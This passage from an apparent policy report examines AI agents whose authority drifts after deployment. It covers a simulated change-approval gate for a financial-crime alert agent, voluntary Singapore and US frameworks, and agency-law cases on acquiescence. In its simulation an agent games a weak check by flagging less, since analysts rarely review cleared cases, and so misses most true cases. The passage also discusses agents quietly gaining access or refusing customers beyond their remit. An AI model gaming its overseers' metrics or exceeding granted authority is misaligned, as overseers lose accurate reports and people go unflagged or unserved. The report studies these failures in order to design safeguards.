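For the first test, let b be the number of past cases that only the new version gets right, c the number that only the old version gets right, and n the number of cases in which that kind of error is possible. The estimated improvement is (b − c)/n, and the lower end of its 95% confidence interval must be above zero. The gate records every decision in a tamper-evident log.

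Akhtyamov tested the gate on simulated alerts about possible financial crime. Partway through, the rule for which cases to flag became narrower, so the old harness raised too many false alarms. In one run, the software proposed that the agent stop treating formal designations, such as a place on a sanctions list, as a reason to flag someone. Among 4,561 cases, this removed 287 false alarms and added four, an improvement of 6.2 percentage points that easily passed the first test. But the gate rejected the change because 864 of the 6,696 previously correct decisions (12.9%) became wrong, as the agent now cleared people it should have flagged.

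For comparison, Akhtyamov replaced the gate with a simpler check that admitted any change that reduced the errors visible in recent work.

| Results over 90 simulated runs | With the gate | With the simpler check |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed | 7,449 | 5,353 |
| Changes admitted | 144 | 550 |
| Admitted changes that increased errors on held-back cases | 0 | 309 |
| Runs that ended with more than 10% of true cases missed | 0 | 49 |

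The simpler check failed because analysts reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of cleared ones. They saw the false alarms but not most of the missed cases, so an agent could look better by flagging less. In one set of runs, the agent's false alarms fell to the ideal level, but it ended up missing an average of 79.7% of the cases it should have flagged. A company that widens an agent's authority because complaints have declined could have the same problem.

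The gate can also be too strict. When the rule changed most drastically, the gate rejected exactly the right correction 24 times, and five of the ten runs never recovered. Raising the tolerance from 0.5% to 1% fixed all ten without letting in a harmful change. The gate also needs past cases labelled under the new rule. With the old labels it rejected all 8,490 proposals, because every correct change looked like a mistake. A person must therefore write down what the new rule requires, and if they write it badly, the software will tune itself to those errors.

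These results come from a simulation without language models. The agent was a fixed rule with some random errors, and the software picked changes from a short menu that included the right answer. A language model that writes its own changes could propose far stranger ones. Akhtyamov also calls the finding of zero harmful changes a weak test, since the held-back cases closely resembled those the gate had used. The contrast with the simpler check is more informative.

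Akhtyamov argues that a bank could describe the menu and the gate in its technical documentation, so that EU law would treat the resulting changes as planned. No supervisor has reviewed this argument. In the simulation, the gate admitted changes without a person's approval, though a bank could add an approval step. Without that step, a person would decide what kinds of change are allowed but would not examine each change. The gate tests accuracy, and an agent can become more accurate while gaining access it shouldn't have, so a bank would need to keep new tools and higher limits off the menu or have a person review them.

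### Voluntary frameworks in Singapore and the United States

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data to what its task requires before they deploy it, and to be able to shut it down. It also advises them to define checkpoints at which a person must approve an action, particularly for high-stakes or irreversible actions such as payments and permanent deletions. Because approvers can become careless, the framework recommends training them and auditing whether their oversight works.

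The framework recommends rolling agents out gradually and continuing to monitor and test them after deployment. This advice covers cases that the EU's test doesn't, including agents that aren't high-risk. The constructed shop could use it to justify planting errors and regularly sampling unread refunds. But the framework is voluntary, so it doesn't oblige anyone to reassess an agent when it changes.

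NIST's work on agent identity is also voluntary, and at an earlier stage. The separate identities it favours would at least show whose authority an agent was using when it changed. But in its February paper, NIST only asked industry about human approval and changes after deployment, and it hasn't set limits on what agents may do.

### Authority by acquiescence

The rules above determine whether a change must be assessed. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, sometimes treats a principal's silence as granting authority. The *Restatement (Second) of Agency*, an influential 1958 summary of American agency law, says that a principal who acquiesces in a series of an agent's acts indicates that the agent may perform similar acts in future.

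In the English case *Hely-Hutchinson v Brayhead*, Brayhead's chairman acted as its managing director although the board had never appointed him to that post. He made contracts on his own and told the board afterwards, and the board accepted this. When the company later tried to escape commitments he had signed, the Court of Appeal held it to them. The court found that he had actual authority because it could be inferred from how he and the board had behaved.

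Courts also recognise apparent authority, which depends on what an outsider could reasonably believe from the principal's conduct. If a principal privately tells an agent to stop, the agent's actual authority ends, but customers who don't know about the instruction may still be entitled to rely on the agent.

An AI agent isn't a legal person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) says that a computer program can't be a legal agent and is a tool of whoever uses it. Chopra and White argued in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that the law could still borrow agency rules to decide when a program's contracts bind the company that runs it. The company would be bound if the program acted within its actual or apparent authority, but might not be if the other party should have realised that something was wrong. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Kolt uses agency law to identify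 problems such as unclear authority and delegation to further agents, but doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on AI agents that act very fast and whose decisions are hard to interpret.

Suppose the hypothetical shop's owner sees in the monthly accounts that the agent has been giving $400 store credits, and says nothing for half a year. If the agent were an employee, it would by then be hard to deny that it had authority to give them. One reason to apply the same reasoning to software is that an owner who kept the benefit of fast settlements couldn't then disown one that turned out badly.

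One serious objection is that a human agent's actual authority depends partly on what the agent reasonably believed the principal wanted, and it's unclear what this would mean for a program. Apparent authority avoids that problem because it depends on the customer's belief instead. Another objection is that an employee who exceeds their authority may be personally liable, whereas the whole loss from an AI agent's mistake falls on the company or the customer.

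Acquiescence also normally requires that the principal knew what was happening. Brayhead's directors, for example, heard about the chairman's contracts. A manager who signs 2,800 refund recommendations without reading them knows that refunds are going out, but not that the agent has started refusing customers who send no photo. If courts inferred consent from that kind of silence, an agent's authority would grow fastest where people paid least attention, but companies could benefit from not checking what their agents do if courts refused to infer it.

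A court may not need agency law to hold the company responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer had relied on a chatbot's wrong description of the airline's bereavement fares. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the customer, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for its content.

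That settles who pays the customer, but not how much the agent should be allowed to do next. Even if the hypothetical shop must honour six months of $400 credits, its owner can set the limit at $50 tomorrow. The safest course is to enforce the new limit in the payment service and tell customers about it, since those who received large credits before may reasonably expect them again.
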